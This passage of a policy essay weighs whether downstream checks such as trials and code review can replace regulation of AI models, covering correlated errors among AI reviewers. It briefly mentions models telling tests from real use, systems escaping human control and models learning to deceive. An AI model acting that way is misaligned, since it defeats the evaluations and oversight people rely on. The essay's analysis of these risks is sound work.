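# When Checks on End Uses Can Stand In for Regulation of AI Models

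## What are upstream regulation and downstream validation?

Many products must pass a check before they reach the public. A new drug goes through clinical trials, a building's plans go to a reviewer, and an aircraft needs a certificate before it carries passengers. These checks apply regardless of how the maker developed the product. As companies begin to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find drugs, design buildings and write software, lawmakers can rely on the existing checks to catch the AI's mistakes, or write rules for the AI itself.

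Upstream regulation places legal duties on the developers of an AI model, whatever the model is later used for. For example, a law might require developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Downstream validation is a test, review or approval of the finished product or decision, at or near the point of use. Examples include a clinical trial of a drug that an AI model proposed and a pharmacist's review of a dose that a model recommended. A country can have both, and the dispute is over how much upstream regulation it needs when it already has downstream validation.

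That dispute would be easier to settle if every AI model had only one use. The developer of a model that only scores loan applications knows what lenders will do with it. A general-purpose model is one that people can put to many different uses, most of which its developer did not choose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that developers of task-specific systems often work alongside their customers, while developers of general-purpose models will find many eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee.

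### From training to a patient

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building one. The developer first collects and cleans the training data. In pre-training, it runs these data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and with feedback that rewards good answers. It can also train the model at this stage to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons.

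The company then combines the model with other components to make a system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Another firm may build on the same model without the filter, so tests of one system do not establish how safe another will be.

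The company can release the model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to watch for abuse and withdraw access. Or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

A second firm then turns the model into an assistant that advises hospital staff on drug doses. This firm is a downstream developer, meaning that it adapts someone else's model or builds a product on it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how such firms work. They may fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of data, or they may write software around it that gives it tools and organises its work in steps. Neither requires much money. In research the paper cites, fine-tuning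 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper also reports that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosted more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

Adaptation can undo the original developer's safety work. Some people remove a model's safety training on purpose, but Williams and colleagues also describe a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened it by accident. Testing the model on the day of its release therefore gives the hospital only limited information about the product it buys a year later.

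The hospital is the user in this story. The patient is what Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the recipient: someone whom the AI's output affects and who had no hand in producing it. (Readers of other work should watch the word "deployer". Reed and colleagues use it for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for the organisation that puts the finished system to work.)

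No one in this chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its uses, while the hospital knows its patients and procedures but may never hear of those weaknesses. The firm in the middle is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet it adapts the product to the setting where harm occurs. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why information about risks does not get passed along: firms keep it confidential, firms may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when components from different firms interact. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that firms building on general-purpose models depend on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves. If those assurances are wrong, the people who check the product may check for the wrong problems.

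### Where law can attach

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) identify seven points between the chip and the harm at which a legislature could intervene. The duties below are examples of what it could require at each point.

| Point in the chain | Who works there | A duty the law could impose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers and manufacturers | Obtain a licence before exporting advanced chips |
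| Cloud computing | Firms that rent out computing power | Verify the identity of foreign customers |
| Data | Firms that collect, sell or label data | Obtain consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans |
| Models | Model developers | Test a model before release and disclose how |
| Applications | Firms that offer products built with AI | Stay below a maximum error rate; report malfunctions |
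| Platforms | Online marketplaces, social networks | Check who is buying dangerous chemicals |
| Use | Businesses, agencies and individuals | Have a qualified person approve high-stakes decisions |

One company can occupy several rows. Google, for example, rents out computing power, holds data through YouTube, develops models and offers applications. Writers differ on where upstream ends. Curl and Rozenshtein use the word only for the first three rows, while Williams and colleagues also include model developers. The term "upstream regulation" follows the broader usage.

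The further upstream a rule applies, the less its drafters can know about the eventual use. The same ability that lets a model write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, also lets it write honest advertising. Limiting the supply of chips slows medical research as well as weapons development. Rules that apply closer to the point of use can be more precise, but someone must then monitor a great many uses.

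It is also not obvious who along the chain should answer for a given harm. A standard principle in accident law puts responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to an AI system that gives a user plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the application firm could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have looked it up elsewhere. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have cost least, so the principle is little more than a starting point.

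### Gates, escapes, errors and misuse

Some legal tools, such as licences and mandatory tests, apply before harm occurs. Others, such as incident reports, orders to remove content and lawsuits, apply afterwards, although the prospect of a lawsuit also makes firms more careful in advance. Prevention is most valuable when harm is irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, and they may guess badly with a general-purpose technology. Firms initially pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to their customers, whereas the initial burden of seeking compensation after harm falls on the victim, who must find the time and money to do so.

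A gate is a check that a product must pass before anyone may use or sell it. Drug approval is a gate, but a duty to report side effects is not, and neither is a lawsuit over a drug that injured people, however large the damages. A gate can cover something as small as a single dose, if the hospital requires a pharmacist to approve each dose that its assistant recommends. Gates also vary in quality. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who review AI recommendations will eventually stop using their own judgment and approve whatever appears on the screen.

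An error is a failure that nobody intends. For example, the assistant might recommend ten times the correct dose, though its developer, the firm that adapted it and the hospital all wanted it to give the right one. Misuse is harm that a user intends, as when a criminal has the same underlying model write code to break into the hospital's computers. In that case the model does what its user asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks similarly, as malfunctions and malicious use. It adds systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI and include the loss of jobs and a decline in critical thinking. Systemic risks can arise even when the model works properly and nobody intends harm.

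An escape is an error or harm that gets past a gate or never goes through one. The tenfold dose escapes if the pharmacist approves it. The criminal's code escapes because nobody submits such code for approval. These two kinds of escape need different fixes, since a more alert pharmacist might stop the next bad dose but better pharmacy checks would not prevent the break-in.

### The model as tool and the model as product

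Whether an AI model's error ever goes through a downstream check depends heavily on what the model is used for.

In the first, a drug company asks the model to suggest molecules that might treat a disease. Chemists make the promising ones, test them in the laboratory and in animals, and then, if the results hold up, give them to volunteers in trials. The model is a tool for finding the product, which is the molecule itself, and the trial measures what that molecule does to people. The model's reasons for suggesting it may have been nonsense, but this does not harm the patient if the drug is safe and works. If it does not work, the trial has a fair chance of showing that.

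In the second job, a patient types a question about chest pain and the model answers. Here the model itself is the product, and no one reviews its answer before the patient acts on it. A regulator could still require a test before the system goes on sale, but the test would cover only a sample of questions, and the patient may well ask something outside that sample.

Tests of this second sort are likely to have other problems too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in real use, a problem it calls the evaluation gap. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which molecules cannot do. Developers also keep updating their systems after release, while an approved molecule stays the same. So when the model is the product, downstream validation has to examine the AI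 system itself, which makes it much less distinct from upstream regulation.

Regulators already use a version of this distinction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* separates software that is itself a medical device, software inside a device, and software used to manufacture or maintain one. The agency made a similar distinction for drugs in draft guidance in January 2025. *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Covington, explains that the draft covers AI that produces information or data to support regulators' decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI for drug discovery because, according to pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand*, discovery comes well before any regulatory decision. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* still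 listed the guidance as a draft in 2026.

The FDA's choice shows that AI can be part of the check on a drug. When a model suggests a molecule, the trial tests that molecule afterwards. But if a model misreads the trial's data, its mistake becomes part of the trial's analysis, so nobody can count on the trial to catch it.

Whether a model is a tool or a product depends on its use, which can change quickly. The hospital's assistant is a tool as long as a pharmacist must approve each dose. If it sends orders directly to an infusion pump, it becomes a product, because its output reaches the patient without anyone approving it. Such direct connections are normal for what Reed and colleagues call agentic AI, meaning systems that receive a goal from a user, choose how to pursue it, and act on the outside world, for example by making payments.

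### Products, processes and the question at issue

Product-based rules apply because of a finished product's properties, regardless of how it was made. For example, a requirement that every new drug be shown to be safe and effective in trials applies equally whether an AI model or a chemist came up with the molecule. Process-based rules apply because of how a product is made, or specify how to make it. A requirement that drug companies document and test any AI model they use to find new molecules would be process-based.

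Writers disagree about whether law should focus on models or on their uses. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, for example, describes many criticisms of model-centred rules as compelling. The laws now in force regulate both to some extent. Much of the disagreement depends on which harms need no rule on the model if the end product is checked.

Downstream validation makes a rule on the model unnecessary only if three conditions hold. First, the harm has to reach people through a product or decision that somebody can examine. Second, the check has to happen before use, since compensation afterwards does not prevent the harm. Third, the check has to stop the harm so dependably that a rule on the model would add little. A useless molecule on its way to a clinical trial is a good candidate for meeting all three. False reassurance about chest pain is a much weaker one, unless someone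 can show that tests before sale predict what the system will tell patients. The criminal's code does not meet even the first condition. The same model can produce all three harms, so whether downstream validation is enough has to be judged separately for each.

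## Why do some want rules on AI's uses and others rules on models?

The best-known argument against relying on models to prevent harm is about misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have. But misuse can also seem like the obvious case for rules on models, because criminals don't submit their code for approval.

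### What the model cannot see

Their main example is phishing. A fraudster who wants an employee to open an infected attachment might ask a model for a short, friendly email that mentions a deadline on the employee's current project and asks them to open the attached file. Honest colleagues send emails like this every day. The infected file makes this one an attack, and the fraudster adds it later without ever showing it to the model. To be certain that the model never helped with phishing, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

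In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor break such an attack into steps. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks out people who have revealed a lot about themselves, writes each of them a tailored message, and uses the passwords they give away to exploit their accounts. They argue that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and that only the attacker's own software, which combines them, reveals the purpose. This is persuasive for the first three steps but less so for the last, because a request to enter somebody's account with a harvested password looks suspicious in itself.

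The 2024 essay makes the same argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. Disinformation poses a similar problem, because a model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true stories for a propagandist to present misleadingly. Research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false posts did.

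A developer could give the model more context, such as extensive personal information about the user. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would make systems less safe, because it would break the security principle that each program should have only the access it needs and would give thieves more personal data to steal.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. The essay originally also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example, but added that many developers reasonably block all nudity anyway, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify.

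That footnote is a significant concession. If the benefits of a blanket refusal can outweigh the harms, then a model's lack of context is not by itself a sufficient reason to reject a rule on the model. It also matters how many valuable uses the refusal would block. For phishing, it would block an absurd number. For detailed instructions on making a pathogen spread more easily, the loss might be small, since few people have a legitimate need to get them from a chatbot.

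In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest and differ mainly over how many exceptions there are.

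Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, because an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account may see a pattern that no single request reveals. But they say the main defences should be at the point of attack, in tools such as email scanners.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns misuse, but most checks on end uses exist to catch errors. They say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that studying models makes sense when the worry is people relying on flawed legal or medical advice. Their essay therefore gives little support to the idea that a pharmacist can handle a model's mistakes without help from its developer.

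### Does regulation already hold AI back?

On errors, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation. They had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organisations use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise, and regulators often enforce the resulting caution. They cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They conclude that regulators are right to emphasise the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency.

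A field's use of old software does not show that regulation kept newer software out. Firms may stay with simple statistical methods because they are cheap and work well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the reasons for the delay need more study.

One of their examples is also less reassuring than the general claim, because caution did not keep a flawed tool out of hospitals. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer during testing but was useless for an early warning.

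The essay also describes how oversight has worked badly in social media. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies have faced less pressure than makers of self-driving cars, and regulators have been slow to act. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the car, and the company suffers for it. Cruise, for instance, fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. Product checks look much more promising for the uses that resemble cars.

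### Motors, hammers and drivers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, defends use-based rules in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* by comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a car. Regulators can work out what might go wrong with a blender, but they can say little about a motor's risks until they know what it will drive. Ng uses the analogy to argue against proposals that single out models trained with a great deal of computation. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a dangerous medical device or machinery in a weapons laboratory, so horsepower is a poor measure of risk.

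In a later letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng extends the analogy to liability. If motor manufacturers had to pay for every harmful use of a motor, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. That might prevent some guided bombs from being built, but it would also deprive the public of dialysis machines.

The motor analogy fits a model inside a single-purpose product better than it fits a chatbot, which people can ask directly for medical advice. A general-purpose model can reach the public with most of its abilities available, often sold by the company that trained it. Ng himself would demand more transparency from a company whose chatbot has 100 million users than from a research project with 100, so his rule would depend partly on the size of the organisation.

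Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial stake in the outcome, compares AI to hammers. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not dictate how to make them. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) adds that lawmakers left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people responsible for how they used them. He also argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with rules on models, while startups cannot. Perault says laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to people who use AI, although prosecutors may need more training and money to enforce them.

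Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, are much less happy with existing law. They argue that a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it relies on laws written for other industries, much as software engineers build up "technical debt" when they take hasty shortcuts that make later work harder. AI reaches people through search engines, browsers and app stores, and they say the United States never dealt with the problems in those markets. If the old laws have gaps there, enforcing them more vigorously will not help.

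Perault's argument is also hard to use in defence of product checks, because the remedies he describes mostly apply after someone has been hurt. The same is true of the two measures that Ng praises in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*: a federal ban on fake product reviews, and a bill to penalise people who create or share sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. These may be good laws, but neither requires a product to pass a check before it is released. "Regulating use" can mean requiring a clinical trial before a product is sold or prosecuting fraud after it happens, and a good argument for prosecuting fraud does not show that clinical trials work.

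Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI systems to people. Everyone is capable of crime, yet the law does not lock everyone up as a precaution. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting that an AI system will meet. A system might later use a tool that did not exist when it was tested. Stoica has an interest in the matter, having co-founded several technology companies. He would keep testing before release as a baseline and centre oversight on continuous, independent assessment of what systems actually do.

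Stoica's comparison with people does not quite support his conclusion. He mentions driving and medicine as activities that society governs well, but both require a licence before a person starts. A medical licence depends on a doctor's general abilities, not on predictions about each future patient, so it is fairly similar to testing a model before release. His point about unforeseen uses also counts against relying on a single approval for a medical chatbot.

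### The case for rules on models

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris told the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons that the most extreme AI risks call for rules on models, while other risks call for rules on applications. Harris called the two approaches complementary. Harris said that nobody can count everything people might do with a tool like ChatGPT, which may serve health care one day and space exploration the next, so dealing with the most extreme risks one use at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole". Harris had in mind models with a high awareness of their own situation, where the danger comes from the model whatever its use.

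*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, by Wang, Selbst and others, starts from the same fact but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because a general-purpose model's uses have so little in common, a rule on the model can only target technical features such as its size. These are easy to measure but often reveal little about harm. A computation threshold might cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation but uses little computation.

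Both conclusions can be correct. Generality makes it hard to list a model's uses and to find a property of the model that tracks the danger. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, on three conditions: rules on conduct are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule exceed its costs. A model rule aimed at useless drug candidates would fail the first condition if trials already catch them. One aimed at help with biological weapons is more likely to meet all three.

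Other critics of use-based rules point to harms that no sector's regulator would see. When Nvidia and IBM suggested that airline regulators handle airline AI, medical regulators handle medical AI, and so on, the Center for AI Policy objected in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) that this would miss both systems that escape human control and misuse that cuts across many uses. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, adds systems that companies use internally and never sell, and harms that build up across many individually harmless products.

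Leicht also objects that regulating AI one harm at a time could sacrifice its benefits. The same model may tutor children and help criminals, and the abilities behind both are hard to separate. A regulator who looks only at scams will see the harm but not the tutoring. Many such regulators could together produce very restrictive rules, even if each acted reasonably.

Some writers want attention to both models and their uses. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier (the most advanced) models, and that frontier developers cannot manage these risks alone.

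### Rules on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that uses and models are both poor triggers for rules on the most advanced AI, and that the rules should instead apply to the large companies that develop it.

Use-based rules leave developers free to experiment, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that they can be a heavier burden than rules on models, since a country has a handful of frontier developers and an enormous number of users. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, apart from small firms, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that makes decisions affecting access to things like jobs, loans and health care. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could have covered the small steps leading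 up to one. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a chatbot.

Businesses filling out such paperwork would also have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some firms would have given up on AI and others would have left decisions about it to senior managers, even though new technologies usually spread best when many people experiment with them.

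This is a good argument against HB 1709, but a weaker one against checks that already exist. Drug companies must run trials anyway, so relying on those trials adds no paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare new rules on AI users with new rules on AI developers, and their comparison doesn't cover checks that predate AI.

They object to how model-based rules use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its drafters later added a minimum computing cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The threshold was a rough way to pick out the next generation of large models.

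In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering. Its answers improve with more computing power and time, and that extra computation does not count as training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Other leading developers soon copied the method. A group of small models working together might also pose as much danger as one large model, even though each took little computation to train.

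Even counting the computation is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the work of generating artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. And if a regulated model produces a method for training its successor with much less computation, the successor might escape the rule. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have reason to stay just below the threshold.

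A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, even though the public currently depends on developers to find them.

They suggest a trigger based on spending. For example, the law could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold. The duties could range from regular disclosure of newly discovered risks to inspections as heavy as those at nuclear plants. They could also cover company practices that are not features of any model, such as how well the company protects its secrets from foreign spies.

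Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators monitor banks continuously because a bank's failings can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. With drugs, they can concentrate on the product, which seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion by so few firms would be easy to spot. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller developers. The trigger would also miss most downstream developers, including a small firm that adapts a model to recommend drug doses, so somebody would still have to check the doses.

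### What the sectors can help to settle

Some of these disputes depend on what future models will be like. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about a model that learns during training to deceive people, which its users would have little ability to detect. Nobody can judge how likely that is from the history of drug trials and building inspections.

We can learn more about ordinary errors. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that regulated fields hold back unreliable AI, trials and reviews should catch most mistakes before they reach patients or finished buildings. More cases like Epic's would be evidence against their view. We can also find out whether the people checking need to know how a model fails. Those who run a drug trial probably do not, but a doctor reading a model's recommendation may need to know a good deal.

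The argument about burden depends on whether existing checks work unchanged for AI. If regulators have to add special tests, relying on those checks saves less. In some fields, there may also be no product failure for anyone to notice. For example, someone denied a loan may never learn that a model made a mistake.

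## What must a check do to catch errors made upstream?

A building inspector can find that a beam is too thin without knowing whether an engineer or a computer program chose it. This is the main attraction of downstream validation. We can work out what a good check requires by following a faulty product from its maker to the person it might hurt, because there are six places along the way where the fault could get through.

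### Six conditions

Every product has to go through the check. If a homeowner builds an extension without a permit, no inspector sees it, so even a skilled inspector can't catch its faults.

The check must also be able to detect the fault. A metal detector at the end of a bakery's production line will find a staple in a loaf but not a splinter of plastic, and running the loaf through twice won't help. Very rare faults are also hard to detect, because a test of any practical length will probably end before one appears.

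A check should be independent of the maker. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule, for example, will probably misunderstand it again when going over the accounts. Hiring a second bookkeeper helps, unless both learned the rule from the same mistaken textbook. Besides having a separate employer, the checker should gain nothing from approving a bad product, and any mistakes the checker makes should differ from the maker's.

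A check also needs enough capacity for its workload. An inspector with time for four restaurant kitchens a day cannot inspect eight as carefully. The extra work leads to a queue if the law keeps each kitchen closed until its inspection, or to quicker inspections if the inspector must clear the list by Friday.

The check should come before any serious harm occurs. Inspecting a finished tower can protect its tenants, but not a worker who fell from the scaffolding during construction.

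Finally, a check has to cover the product in the form people use. A certificate for a house's wiring means little once the owner has added three circuits. AI products are especially prone to this problem because downstream developers change models after their release. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, add that the parts attached to a model can affect one another. They imagine an employee writing "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a separate AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the employee's passing stress leads to a formal report. Testing each part separately could easily miss this.

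### Counting the escapes

Whether a check detects faults, is independent and has enough capacity are all matters of degree. Together they determine what share of errors it catches, and a simple formula gives the number it lets through:

escapes = N × p × (1 − s)

Here N is the number of products, p is the share of them with errors, and s is the share of those errors that the check catches.

Suppose an engineering firm produces 1,000 designs a year, then adopts an AI tool that lets it produce 20,000 a year with half the error rate.

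| Invented situation | Designs | Faulty designs | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 2% have errors, reviewers catch 95% | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| With AI: 1% have errors, reviewers catch 95% | 20,000 | 200 | 10 |
| With AI: overloaded reviewers catch only 80% | 20,000 | 200 | 40 |
| With AI: 30% of errors fall in a shared blind spot, reviewers catch 95% of the rest | 20,000 | 200 | 67 |

In the last row, 60 of the 200 faulty designs have errors that neither the AI tool nor the reviewers can detect, so all 60 pass review. The reviewers also miss 7 of the other 140.

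In the second row, ten times as many faulty designs get through, even though the designs have improved and the reviewers are as good as before. To bring the number back to one, the reviewers would have to catch 99.5% of errors. But each design is safer, since the chance that it is faulty and gets through has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the new designs replace worse ones from other firms, the public is better off. In the last two rows, each design is less safe than in the first, because that chance rises to 1 in 500 and then to about 1 in 300.

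The formula also helps in choosing between improving the model and improving the check. In the second row, halving either the model's error rate or the share of errors that reviewers miss would leave 5 escapes. With the shared blind spot, halving the model's error rate would leave about 34 escapes, assuming that the blind spot still held 30% of the errors, whereas reviewers who caught every error outside the blind spot would still miss 60. Upstream regulation is therefore most useful where the checkers share the model's blind spots.

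The formula doesn't account for severity, so a leaking roof and a collapsing bridge each count as one escape. It also leaves out harm before the check and changes people make after it. It assumes that reviewers see every design. If they saw only 90%, and the rest were just as likely to be faulty, 29 faulty designs would escape in the second row instead of 10. The formula also treats p and s as unrelated, which may be wrong, because a model that improves by eliminating its obvious mistakes leaves reviewers with the subtle ones, which are harder to catch.

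### When the work outruns the reviewers

Software development is the best place to look for evidence on capacity, because AI has already increased output there and companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes, which somebody normally reviews) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

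The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, with reviewers leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

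The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly, though one might have expected more bad code to get through. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are right to claim no more than that, because reversals don't reveal defects that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

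Even if reversals stay a steady share of pull requests, their number grows as the total grows. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reversals had grown to 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. These figures also don't measure how well the reviewers were doing. If AI made the code better, reviewers could have missed a larger share of the errors without any rise in the share of reversals.

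Other fields may not cope as well. This was one company, enthusiastic about AI and with a generous budget for it. Programmers can often reverse a bad change quickly, but builders cannot do the same with a concrete foundation. The company was also free to replace human reviewers with software. If a law had required a named official to approve each product, the result would have been a backlog. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that firms with this freedom will use it. In its theoretical model, the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of expert checking rises, so firms come under pressure to release work that no human has verified.

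### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes as AI makers?

AI review could ease a shortage of human reviewers, but it may be less independent. If one language model writes the code and another reviews it, the second may be wrong about the same things as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such overlap in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Matching errors matter because a checker that made a different mistake would still disagree with the maker, and somebody could then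 investigate.

These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may come from wrong options that anyone might find plausible.

Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the two models came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge the written answers of others, and each judge tended to favour models that made mistakes similar to its own. One judge rated a small model from its own family above a larger, more accurate rival. If this trend continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve but will also become worse at catching each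 other's errors.

The models in both studies are now old. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 more recent ones and found that every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the result shows that shared failures have not disappeared.

How much does a given overlap weaken a check? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If the first wrongly accepts a share a of them, the second a share b, and the correlation between their errors is r, then the share that both accept is:

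a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose the maker errs on 10% of the claims and the checker on 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both err on 0.5% of the claims, so the checker catches 95% of the maker's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of 15 models. If the maker's and checker's errors were correlated to that degree, both would err on about 2.1% of the claims, and the checker would catch only 79% of the maker's errors. A fairly modest correlation thus weakens the check about as much as the overload in the invented example.

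Using a checker from a different developer may do little to catch upstream errors. When Gorbett and colleagues tested this with judgments read from the models' internal activity, the checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

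Adding more AI checkers does not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent, but the comparison favours humans because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

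### Checking finished work

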